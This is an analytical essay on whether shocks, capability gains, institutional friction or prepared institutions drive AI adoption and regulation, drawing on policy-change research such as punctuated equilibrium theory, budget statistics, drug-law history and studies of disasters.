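# Do Crises or Steady Capability Gains Drive AI Adoption and Regulation?

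## What would it mean for crises to drive AI adoption and regulation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) adoption is the lasting use of AI by people and organisations. AI regulation is the set of rules governments impose on those who build or use it. People who work on AI governance, the field that studies how societies should manage the technology, disagree about what drives adoption and regulation. Many expect organisations and governments to change their approach to AI only after a crisis. Others think the main causes are steady improvement in what AI systems can do, pressure that builds over years, or the slow work of founding agencies and drafting rules.

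Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV at the 2026 AI summit in India that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. This second-hand forecast from an unnamed executive shows what some insiders expect, but very little about how governments behave. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from history that crises prompt governments to act. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the US Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in less than a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. But Sputnik is an awkward example for the crisis view, because it was a technical achievement that frightened people without hurting anyone. AI policy has involved the same mixture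 of progress and alarm throughout its history.

### Why adoption and regulation need separate answers

A shock can force adoption directly. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, people who could work from home had to do so and use video calls. An accident can only influence legislation indirectly, by changing what legislators pay attention to and what their voters will accept. Legislators still have to draft a law and win a majority for it.

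Adoption and regulation also differ in how long they last. A law stays in force until somebody repeals it, but people keep using a tool only if they find it worthwhile, so a million people trying a chatbot in a week is not yet adoption. A new law is not always a real change either. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that many laws passed after disasters simply send more money to existing programmes. Crises might therefore drive adoption without driving regulation, or the reverse.

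### Shocks, focusing events and warning shots

An exogenous shock is a sudden event whose cause lies outside the system under study. The pandemic was exogenous to office technology because makers of video software didn't cause it, but it was not exogenous to public health policy, because failures of preparation contributed to it. Some theories of policy define shocks much more broadly. According to DeLeo and colleagues, one school counts recessions and shifts in public opinion as external shocks, and another counts court rulings. Under such broad definitions, nearly every law follows some recent shock, so the claim that shocks cause laws becomes very hard to refute.

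"Focusing event" is a narrower term. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced it in 1984 and used it loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event more strictly, as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm may come. Under his definition, policymakers and the public also learn of the event at virtually the same time.

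The word "potential" matters because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Researchers can therefore select events by their features and then see what followed. If they selected events by their consequences, they would be assuming that crises drive change, which is what they are trying to test.

DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 does not meet this definition. Experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it was not confined to one place. The pandemic is therefore a good test of whether an outside shock can change how people work, but we can learn little from it about how governments react to a sudden accident.

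The term "warning shot" comes from discussions of AI safety. Here it means an event short of catastrophe that draws attention to a larger future AI risk, either by causing harm or by demonstrating a dangerous ability. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry uses the term differently, reserving it for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by making people worry about the next one. It calls anything milder that raises concern a "warning sign".

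*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also quotes an objection that the term "warning shot" is circular: people promise to believe in a risk once an event convinces them of it, but can dismiss every actual event as a minor bug because nothing terrible happened. Birkland's "potential" offers a way to avoid this circularity, by defining a warning shot by the event and not the reaction to it. A warning shot that everyone ignored would then still count as one, and would be evidence against the theory that warning shots produce action.

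### How a policy window opens

A policy window is a short period in which a previously infeasible policy change becomes politically possible. The idea is part of Kingdon's multiple streams framework, which grew out of the "garbage can" model that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that the model treats an organisation as a place where problems, solutions and decision-makers come and go independently and combine in unpredictable ways. People may start with a solution and look for a problem it fits just as often as they start with a problem and look for a solution.

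Kingdon applied this to government and described three streams:

- **Problems.** Many conditions compete for officials' attention. Statistics and evaluations of existing programmes can raise one of them, but often not far enough, and a focusing event then supplies the push.
- **Solutions** (Kingdon's "policy stream"). Specialists inside and outside government develop proposals. Few survive, because a proposal has to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with prevailing values.
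- **Politics.** This covers the national mood, the strength of interest groups and who holds office.

A window opens when the three streams can meet, but someone usually has to join them. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and money in a proposal and present it as the answer to whatever problem has just become urgent. They can do this because most problems are ambiguous. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), an early attempt to apply the framework to AI risk, borrows the example of AIDS. More data can show how the disease spreads, but it can't settle whether AIDS is a medical, educational or moral issue. A person who frames the problem for others therefore has a good chance of having their remedy chosen.

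Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that solutions may have to exist before a problem becomes prominent, because attention often moves on before anyone can design a response from scratch. This differs from the textbook sequence, in which policymakers identify a problem, consider options and then decide. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows for policy change close without being used.

Two American cases show how crises that draw attention to a problem can have different results when the other streams differ. Congress had been deadlocked for years over oil spill law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings also draw attention but seldom lead to new law, partly because rival groups put forward many competing accounts of the problem.

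A window can also open without a disaster. Perry and Uuk's example of a missed window is health care reform under Bill Clinton, who made it a priority in the 1992 campaign. The election opened the window, and the bill's failure closed it. Kingdon's framework is therefore compatible with crises driving policy and with crises rarely mattering. That flexibility has made it popular. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. Almost any law will fit the three streams in hindsight, so finding out whether crises caused a policy change requires claims that could turn out false.

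### Four hypotheses and their predictions

The *shock hypothesis* is the simplest version of the crisis view, that shocks cause change and little happens without them. If it is right, new rules and habits should cluster just after shocks, and worse shocks should bring bigger changes. The changes should also come quickly or not at all if, as the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972, public alarm fades once people see what a solution would cost.

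The *capability hypothesis* says that AI adoption and regulation change in proportion to capability gains, which are improvements in what AI systems can do or reductions in the cost of doing it. Firms adopt AI tools as they become worth paying for, and governments regulate AI systems as they become powerful enough to need it. Adoption and regulation should therefore both follow fairly smooth curves over time, with no sudden change at the dates of famous accidents.

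The *friction hypothesis* holds that governments and large organisations respond late to growing problems because they can attend to few things at once and have many internal hurdles to clear. Pressure builds until almost any trigger can set off a large, abrupt response. (Punctuated equilibrium theory, which describes policy as long stability broken by occasional jumps, rests on a similar mechanism.) The size of the change should depend on how much pressure has built up, so a minor event late in the build-up can achieve more than a major one early on. As some support for this, DeLeo and colleagues cite O'Donovan's 2017 finding that policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience with the same problem rather than after single events.

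Finally, under the *institution hypothesis*, agencies, technical standards, expert networks and unfinished drafts shape most of a policy over years, and a shock only determines when it is enacted. The best evidence for this would be a post-crisis law that closely matches a pre-crisis draft, or two countries that respond differently to the same shock because only one had an agency ready. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) applies this thinking to strategy and argues that advocates should have used the first AI policy window to build government safety institutes instead of pushing early for binding rules.

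| Hypothesis | Timing | Size | Permanence | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Soon after a shock, rarely otherwise | Grows with the severity and visibility of the shock | Fades with attention unless a law or habit fixes it in place | Aims at the harm that has just occurred |
| Capability | Tracks performance and price, crisis or no crisis | Proportional to the gain | Lasts while the technology stays useful or dangerous | Follows what new systems can do |
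| Friction | Long quiet, then a jump after almost any trigger | Depends on the backlog, not the trigger | Lasts, since the pressure predates the trigger | Covers problems older than the trigger |
| Institution | Follows the drafting calendar; a shock moves the date | Depends on the agencies and drafts in place | Lasts while the institutions do | Resembles drafts from before the shock |

Timing is the weakest of these tests, although people cite it most. A law that passes six months after an accident fits the shock, friction and institution hypotheses equally well. Size and content distinguish them better. More than one hypothesis can also be true, since capability might govern adoption while friction governs regulation. Even a crisis that only sets the date of a rule matters, because AI changes so fast that a rule arriving five years late may govern systems that nobody uses any more.

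### Telling a shock from a capability gain

The main difficulty is that the supposed causes are hard to separate in AI, as ChatGPT shows. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days (Willison, 2025). The launch post describes a modest technical step, although the release looks like a leap (OpenAI, 2022). The company trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, apart from slight differences in data collection. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022, so much of the ability was months old by the time the public noticed it.

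ChatGPT's new feature was a free website where anyone could talk to the model. Whether that is a capability gain depends on how one reads the definition, because the model had not improved much but had become much easier and less expensive for ordinary people to use. ChatGPT also meets most of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event, since it was sudden and unusual, and officials discovered it when everyone else did. It meets the harm criterion least clearly, because at most it revealed harms that might come later and might fall on anyone.

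ChatGPT's release was not exogenous. OpenAI chose the date, and according to a Forbes account that Willison quotes, the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn and then reversed course, partly because image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a rush of activity in AI, so progress in the field helped to produce the shock. Its effect on law is also mixed. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, says that stakeholders had pointed out the gap in the EU's draft AI law by August 2021 and that ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that gave the early warning, so the account partly credits Uuk's own employer with foresight.

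Accidents raise a similar problem. An AI system can break into a company's network only if it is good enough at hacking, and it will have more chances to do so once many people use it. Greater capability therefore leads to incidents, and it may also lead governments to regulate through test results and expert advice. If rules follow incidents, the incidents may have caused the rules, or better models may have caused both. A study of how a pandemic affected remote work does not have this problem, because improvements in video calling did not cause the virus.

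The line between a sudden event and a gradual trend is blurred. DeLeo and colleagues note that indicators of a problem can push it onto the agenda much as a disaster would if they accumulate fast enough, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. A quick run of alarming test results from new AI models might well do the same without any single event.

### What would count as evidence

The most useful tool is a counterfactual trend, an estimate of what would have happened without the shock. In the simplest version, one extends the line from the years before the shock and measures the gap between that line and what actually occurred:

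effect in year *t* = observed value in year *t* − value on the old trend in year *t*

Suppose 10% of firms use a tool and the share has been rising by two points a year. On that trend, the share would reach 12% next year and 20% in year five. If a shock lifts it to 22% next year, the immediate effect is ten points. If the share is 30% in year five, the ten-point gain has lasted. If it is 20%, the shock only brought forward adoption that would have happened anyway. A straight line is a crude forecast, particularly when adoption was already speeding up, and if a better product arrives at the same time as the shock, this comparison will attribute the effects of both to the shock.

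Laws are harder to treat this way because a country passes a given statute only once. Researchers have to use drafts and legislative calendars from before the event in place of a trend, or compare the country with places the event did not affect.

A fair count has to start from the events and include shocks that produced nothing, because anyone who starts from famous laws and looks backwards will nearly always find a crisis. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, though the politics that follow vary with the type of event and how well organised the interested groups are. However, a change in what officials discuss is well short of a new rule.

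Other changes came without an apparent shock. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government curated between 2016 and 2020, and found minimal attention to focusing events. The government was building an AI agenda, at least on paper, without a disaster to prompt it. China published rules on "deep synthesis", a category that covers much of what is now called generative AI, on 25 November 2022. As Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* observes, this was five days before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT cannot have caused them. Neither case proves that binding rules can arise without a shock, because the US documents were not binding and an earlier scandal over faked videos could have moved the Chinese regulator. Showing that a rule had no crisis behind it would require searching for such a scandal and finding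 none.

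## Does policy move in jumps, and do shocks cause them?

Most statistical research on policy change uses government budgets rather than laws. Governments set budgets every year, in money, for dozens of programmes, so researchers can collect thousands of changes without first deciding which ones were important. In nearly every budget studied, most yearly changes are tiny, a surprising number are enormous, and few fall in between. The shock hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern could also arise without a crisis. Where the jumps occur and what came before them are more useful evidence.

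### Punctuated equilibrium theory

The leading explanation is punctuated equilibrium theory, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They argued that during the long periods of stability, officials and interest groups share a "policy image", an accepted view of what the issue is about, and settle matters in a familiar "venue", such as one agency or congressional committee. Stability ends when a different image takes hold or opponents find a more sympathetic venue.

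A disaster can upset an arrangement like this, but so can other things. *Policy Macropunctuations* (Jones, Baumgartner and True, 2002) attributes punctuations (policy changes far larger than the usual yearly adjustment) to new ways of thinking about a problem, newly mobilised groups and changes in institutions, which reinforce one another. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) summarises the theory as treating stability, rather than crisis, as the normal state of politics.

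The 1993 book dealt more with policy areas than with how individual officials make decisions. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, explained those decisions with a theory they call disproportionate information processing. Officials have far more information than they can use. Ideally they would weight every indicator of a problem by its relevance and reliability, add the results into an index, and adjust policy whenever the index moved. In practice they watch one or two indicators and neglect the rest. Errors build up because the neglected problems keep changing while policy stays the same. When officials can no longer ignore the errors, they rush to correct them and often overcorrect.

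One of their examples is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. American policymakers already had plenty of information about problems in the prison, but they treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters published photographs. The photographs mainly led officials to give the problem more weight.

Jones and Baumgartner also ran a simulation. They generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none of them normally distributed, and added the five together with equal weight. The sums were almost exactly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 2.94. (Kurtosis is the older statistic for "fat tails", or an excess of extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.) When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65.

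This result still leaves room for shocks to affect policy. The favoured indicator was itself uneven, and Jones and Baumgartner concede that a normally distributed indicator would have produced a result closer to a normal distribution. Officials who fixate on one indicator pass its jumps straight into policy. If they mainly watch accident reports, accidents will move policy more than they should.

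Institutions add a further delay. In the simplest version of the model,

R = bS − C

where R is the change in policy, S is the strength of the signal from outside, b is the benefit of acting on it, and C is the cost of reaching a decision. Weak signals do not cover the cost, so nothing happens. Jones and Baumgartner suggest that C may shrink as the signal gets stronger, because people who would normally block a change can join the bandwagon and push for more than the signal calls for.

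### How policy can jump without a crisis

Suppose the need for stricter rules on a chemical grows by one unit a year, and the government acts only when policy has fallen ten units behind, at which point it closes the whole gap. Policy then jumps by ten units every ten years and doesn't change in between, even without any accident, scandal or change of leader.

Now add one accident that raises the need by two units.

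| Year of the accident | Gap before it | Gap after it | What happens to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 3 | 5 | Nothing at the time; the next jump comes in year 8 instead of year 10 |
| Year 8 | 8 | 10 | A jump of ten units at once |

People who lived through the year 8 accident would credit it with all ten units of reform, although it supplied only two and the reform would have come two years later without it. The year 3 accident also brought reform forward by two years, but hardly anyone would connect it with a law passed five years afterwards. To force a change before much had built up, an accident would have to supply nearly all ten units itself. If a minor incident is followed by a sudden burst of AI rules, most of the burst's size could therefore come from years of steady capability gains.

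Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare this mechanism to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while pressure builds, and the quake's force comes from that stored pressure, not from a sudden extra push. They add that in politics the threshold for change falls when officials are already attending to a related problem and rises when a war or an economic crisis absorbs their attention. An accident might therefore bring about a change by temporarily lowering the threshold, even if it doesn't add to the underlying need.

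### Why fat tails do not identify the cause

Researchers usually measure how punctuated a set of changes is by its L-kurtosis. To calculate it, draw four changes at random and put them in order from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, x₄. Then

L-kurtosis = average of [(x₄ − x₁) − 3(x₃ − x₂)] ÷ (2 × average gap between two changes drawn at random)

L-kurtosis is high when the middle values are close together and the outer ones are far apart. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of 0.123. Single outliers affect L-kurtosis less than they affect ordinary kurtosis.

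In the long run, the yearly changes in the chemical example have an L-kurtosis of 0.55, close to the figure for the US federal budget. The match is a coincidence, since a threshold of five units would give 0.20 and one of twenty would give 0.76. But the example shows that changes can have a high L-kurtosis without any shock.

A government with no friction, which responds to every change in need at once and in full, can have the same L-kurtosis as the previous government, which had friction but no shocks. If the need stays flat in most years but a disaster raises it by ten units about once a decade, policy doesn't change in nine years out of ten and jumps by ten units in the tenth, so the L-kurtosis is again 0.55. To tell whether friction or shocks caused the jumps, researchers have to compare programmes or institutions, or measure the need itself.

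### Where American spending jumps

Baumgartner and Epp's conference paper *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) took the first of these routes. It covers 3,581 yearly changes in US federal spending between 1947 and 2009, with an L-kurtosis of 0.571. They labelled the top 5% and the bottom 5% of changes as punctuations. This definition fixes the total at 360, so the informative result is how the punctuations are spread across years and programmes.

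A new president made no difference. In a president's first budget year 10.12% of changes were punctuations, against 10.04% in later years. Over the six decades the punctuations spread fairly evenly, apart from a spike of large increases in 2009, the year of the stimulus package that followed the financial crisis. That spike is the clearest mark of a shock in the whole series. Between programmes the differences were much larger:

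| Spending category | Large increases | Large cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief and insurance | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| General property and records management | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Farm income stabilisation | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Housing assistance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Pollution control and abatement | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Medicare | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Security | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumer and occupational health and safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |

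(The text of the paper gives 29 punctuations for disaster relief, but its table has 26.)

Baumgartner and Epp attribute the contrast between disaster relief and Social Security, the public pension scheme, to what each programme responds to. The number of older Americans changes slowly and predictably, while hurricane damage varies greatly from year to year. So shocks do cause jumps in spending, at least in programmes that exist to deal with shocks. But 15 of the 26 jumps in disaster relief were cuts, presumably because spending fell back once the government had paid for the damage. Spending changed while the policy of paying for storm damage stayed the same, so these jumps are weak evidence that crises produce new policy. The category for government property and records fits the shock hypothesis even less well, because it has no obvious connection with disasters yet had more jumps than farm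 support.

Public attention had a modest effect at best. Baumgartner and Epp had only 110 observations for this test, so they widened their definition of a punctuation to the top and bottom 10%. Among topics that appeared on the *New York Times* front page an average of two days out of three, 23% of spending changes were punctuations, compared with 19% for other topics. The 23% represents only six of 26 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Public opinion had a stronger association with spending. After an unusually large shift in the public mood on a topic, 34% of spending changes were punctuations, compared with 17% otherwise. But opinion can shift because of an accident, a campaign or years of experience, so this finding doesn't support any one of the four hypotheses over the others.

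Tax revenue also moves in jumps. In the 50 American states its L-kurtosis ranged from 0.407 in South Carolina to 0.983 in Connecticut, and states with more punctuated revenue tended to have more punctuated spending, though the relationship was weak. Baumgartner and Epp conclude that even a government without friction would produce occasional punctuations if it responded to revenue, news coverage or public opinion. This is a concession from Baumgartner, who helped found the theory that treats friction as the main cause of punctuations.

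### Could shocks explain the whole pattern?

Jones and Baumgartner argue that outside shocks cannot explain the general pattern of policy jumps, though they accept that an outside event may explain any particular jump. A national government faces thousands of problems, and in any year some get worse while others improve. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences approaches a normal distribution even if the individual influences are not normally distributed. A government that responded in proportion to all of them should therefore produce normally distributed budget changes. Real budget changes never follow this distribution, so Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern to how governments handle information.

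The argument assumes that inputs from the outside world are normally distributed, which nobody has verified. In *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019), Desmarais shows that the usual assumptions lead to normally distributed inputs only if their spread stays constant over time. But some years are calm and others turbulent, and pooling them can produce a distribution with fat tails even if each year's is normal. Desmarais found this kind of changing spread in the answers to a major public opinion survey question. Turbulent periods could therefore account for some of the jumps that the theory attributes to friction.

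The comparison of institutions by Baumgartner and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty. Institutions within one country face the same wars, recessions and scandals, so any difference between them must have another source. In the United States, bill introductions, which a single member can make with little effort, had an L-kurtosis of 0.21 in the House and 0.23 in the Senate. Budgets, which need agreement among many people, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. In Denmark and Belgium, too, changes were more punctuated where decisions were harder to reach. The ranking is not perfect, since American statutes scored lower (0.25) than House hearings (0.33), even though passing a law is harder than holding a hearing. Even so, this is the best evidence that friction contributes to jumps independently of shocks.

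Baumgartner and colleagues also describe a study of French government spending since 1820 that directly tested the effect of major shocks. Years of war and foreign occupation made the distribution more extreme, but when the researchers removed those years, spending was still clearly punctuated, and nearly as strongly.

Shocks are more prominent in the total size of a government's budget. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, studied US spending from 1791 to 2010 and found periods of steady exponential growth, separated by breaks that coincided with wars or economic collapse. The two findings are compatible because a world war or a depression affects every programme at once and can reset the whole budget, while friction still shapes the ordinary competition between programmes. Most events that people call AI warning shots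 would be far smaller than a war and would start as one problem among many competing for attention.

### The dispute over a general law

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that budget changes followed a power law in every case studied. The cases were national budgets in the United States, Canada and five European countries, along with American state budgets and Danish local ones. Under a power law, the frequency of a change of size x is proportional to x^−α, where α is a constant, so each doubling in size reduces the frequency by the same factor. The points form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. If budgets follow such a law, the same process could generate both small and enormous changes, and the enormous ones would need no special explanation.

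Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, objects that a straight line on such a chart is not enough to establish a power law, because several other fat-tailed distributions look straight too. Fatke re-examined total, domestic and defence spending in the United States, using 204 yearly changes for each. He fitted a power law to the largest changes in each series, generated artificial data from it, and measured how often the artificial data fitted worse than the real data. A share of 0.1 or less would have ruled out a power law, and the results lay between 0.25 and 0.62. But three rival distributions (the exponential, the log-normal and the Weibull) fitted the data about equally well. Each test relied on no more than 69 large changes, which is too few to tell which distribution is correct.

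The finding that budgets have fat tails holds up despite this criticism, but the claim of a general law remains unproven. Some researchers also doubt that L-kurtosis is the right measure. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a debate over several alternatives, and *Why we should use the Gini coefficient to assess punctuated equilibrium theory* argues for a statistic better known as a measure of income inequality. None of these measures can separate friction from shocks, because they would all give the same score to the two imaginary governments described above.

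### The case for gradual change

Other scholars think this approach overlooks slow change. Charles Lindblom, who popularized incrementalism, the view that policy moves in small steps, argued in 1979 that a fast series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large one. *How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner 2024) traces this argument through later work. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen developed a theory of gradual institutional change, part of a literature on institutions that shift over decades, sometimes unnoticed. Benjamin Cashore and Michael Howlett studied forestry in the Pacific Northwest, where regulators responded step by step to demands to protect endangered species. Logging practices there changed fundamentally, though no single year stood out.

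If these scholars are right, governments sometimes adjust roughly in proportion to a problem, as the capability hypothesis supposes they will with AI, and no backlog builds up. Grace Skogstad's comparison of farm policy in the 1990s suggests that gradual adjustment can help a system survive. European governments reformed their system of state support gradually and it endured, while the American system did not change until its opponents overthrew it.

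Looking at policy one year at a time can miss large changes that build up slowly, as two American programmes show. After adjustment for inflation, spending on housing assistance jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975. Spending on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, grew fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, more than three times what housing assistance received after its jump. Yet Baumgartner and Epp count eleven punctuations for housing assistance and one for Medicare.

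Large jumps may also cancel out. Segal and Baumgartner cite a study of more than 1,000 Texas school districts in which many budget punctuations reversed immediately. They also cite a study of American state budgets in which the more punctuated areas of spending grew less in the long run.

To test the gradualist view, Segal and Baumgartner put federal budget changes back in chronological order. They grouped 3,699 yearly changes from 1947 to 2014 into runs in which a programme's spending kept moving in one direction, ignoring any one-year reversal that the following year more than undid. Almost 65% of the changes fell in runs of four years or more. If the direction of each change were random, like a coin toss, about 31% would fall in unbroken runs of that length, and more would if brief reversals were ignored. Still, the typical growing run of four years or more increased a programme's spending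 by 112% in total, compared with 31% for shorter ones, so slow accumulation matters.

Gradualists should also expect changes within long runs to be smoother than other changes, but they were not. The L-kurtosis was 0.584 within runs of four years or more and 0.574 elsewhere. Even runs of ten years or longer had an L-kurtosis of 0.511, far above the 0.123 of a normal distribution. Growth was also very uneven between programmes. Six of the 202 long growing runs accounted for half of all the percentage growth. Those six, which included space flight between 1955 and 1965, combined years of steady increase with one or more sudden leaps.

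Segal and Baumgartner conclude that governments usually respond out of proportion to a problem, even when they keep moving in the same direction. They have good evidence that long-term change isn't smooth. Their evidence about the cause is weaker, because they pooled calm programmes with volatile ones, and such a mixture can have fat tails whether or not officials react late. The result does rule out the common view that policy must be either gradual or punctuated, since a single programme can be both over a decade or two.

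### How far budget findings apply to regulation

The friction mechanism should apply to regulation at least as strongly as to budgets. A legislature has to set a budget every year but doesn't have to revisit an old safety law, so the gap between rules and problems may have longer to grow.

The measurements work less well for regulation, which has no common unit like the dollar. Baumgartner and colleagues report an L-kurtosis of 0.25 for both American statutes and executive orders, about half the figure for budgets. That score comes from counting the statutes or orders on each topic, which treats a ban and a technical amendment as equal, so it cannot show whether the rules themselves changed more gradually than spending.

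Spending figures can fail to show a regulatory jump. Consumer and occupational health and safety had no budget punctuations between 1947 and 2009, although the US Food and Drug Administration gained major new powers in 1962, after the thalidomide tragedy and years of slow preparation inside the agency. Looking only for landmark laws can also miss small steps, which made up most of Colorado's policy activity on oil and gas between 2007 and 2019. According to *Policy Dynamics*, the state adopted 55 policies in that period, some of which added requirements while others removed or changed existing ones.

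Formulas also protect some budgets from friction. Social Security spending, for example, adjusts each year without any legislator having to notice a problem. Baumgartner and Epp found an L-kurtosis of 0.454 for such mandatory programmes, against 0.579 for domestic programmes that Congress funds at its discretion. Most regulation, including most safety rules, has no such formula, so it usually changes only when someone decides to change it.

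## How often do disasters lead to new domestic rules?

Disasters usually draw attention to a problem and often lead legislators to introduce bills, but many bring no new rules. People overestimate how often disasters lead to new rules when they start from famous laws instead of a list of disasters.

Attention here means news coverage, public concern and official debate. A bill is a formal proposal, and an enacted rule is one that has taken legal effect. People often treat evidence about one of these outcomes as evidence about another.

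### The selection problem

Suppose researchers follow 50 countries for 20 years, which gives them 1,000 country-years. For each country-year, they record whether a disaster struck and whether a new safety law followed within a year.

| | Country-years | New laws | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disaster | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Without a disaster | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |

Only 10 of the 100 disasters were followed by a law, but a law was 18 times as likely after a disaster as in a quiet year. Those 10 laws were also most of the 15 passed, so a historian who studied only the laws might conclude that disasters usually produce them, while studying only the disasters could make them seem unimportant. A fair test needs both rows of the table, including the quiet years in which no law passed.

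Hurka warns in *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control* that researchers who study only the events that had an impact will exaggerate the power of such events.

### American drug law

American drug law is the standard example in favour of the shock hypothesis. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the product for safety. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

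Both laws came soon after a disaster, but work on them had begun years earlier. In 1933, reformers introduced a bill to replace the old drug law, but it stalled. The sulfanilamide deaths revived the bill and prompted lawmakers to add a safety review before drugs could be sold.

The content of the 1962 law fits the shock hypothesis less well. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices. The law's most important new requirement was evidence of effectiveness, but thalidomide was a dangerous sedative, not an ineffective one. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept it off the American market under the existing rules.

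In *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces the effectiveness requirement to the agency's own officials. Between the two laws, they built up scientific staff and review procedures, and came to believe that they could not judge a drug's safety without asking whether it worked. Much of the 1962 law wrote into statute what the agency was already trying to do. But thalidomide affected the law's content as well as its timing. Senators had weakened Kefauver's bill in committee shortly before the story reached the American public, and they strengthened it again afterwards.

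### Countries and cities after natural disasters

Two cases chosen because they are famous cannot show how often disasters lead to new rules. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) instead starts with disasters and examines whether exposure to them is associated with policy change. It measures policy change using the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations programme under which governments scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

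For each of 85 countries, they measured how much the average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They then compared that change with the number and severity of the country's disasters in 2007–2011, relative to its own long-run average. These long-run averages came from a database of 10,976 events going back to 1970.

Countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual tended to report slightly less progress, but the relationship was very weak. This was true whether Nohrstedt and colleagues counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Japan's losses, which included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times its 30-year average, and its score did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement. The largest was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

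About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, so policy was changing, but not especially in those hit by disasters. This is closer to what the institution hypothesis predicts, since all these governments were working through the same checklist and reporting on it every two years.

Nobody outside the governments checked the study's scores, and officials may have graded themselves more harshly after a disaster exposed weaknesses, which would hide real reform. The database includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred, and many events of that size are too small or routine to draw national attention. An average over 22 activities would also barely change if a country passed one strict new flood law. The result is therefore evidence against the general claim that more disasters bring more reform, but weaker evidence about the effect of rare catastrophes.

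Some of the same researchers then studied cities, where voters can put pressure on officials more directly. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 actions that the cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as building flood defences or planning evacuation routes. Of these actions, 47% dealt with a type of disaster that had recently struck the region. This may not be evidence of learning, because a city on a river that floods often has reason to build defences whether or not the last flood was recent.

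Once the researchers allowed for city size and national political conditions, neither the number of disasters nor the number of deaths had much effect on most kinds of action. Larger cities and those in politically stable countries did more regardless of the disasters they had experienced. Economic losses led to more action against the same type of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and a strong tradition of appointing officials on merit. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that damage may mobilise powerful economic interests, while victims' groups have fewer resources. They also note that nearly all the stable countries were rich, so wealth could explain both the large losses and the ability to respond. The city records do not include the date each action began, so some may predate the disasters.

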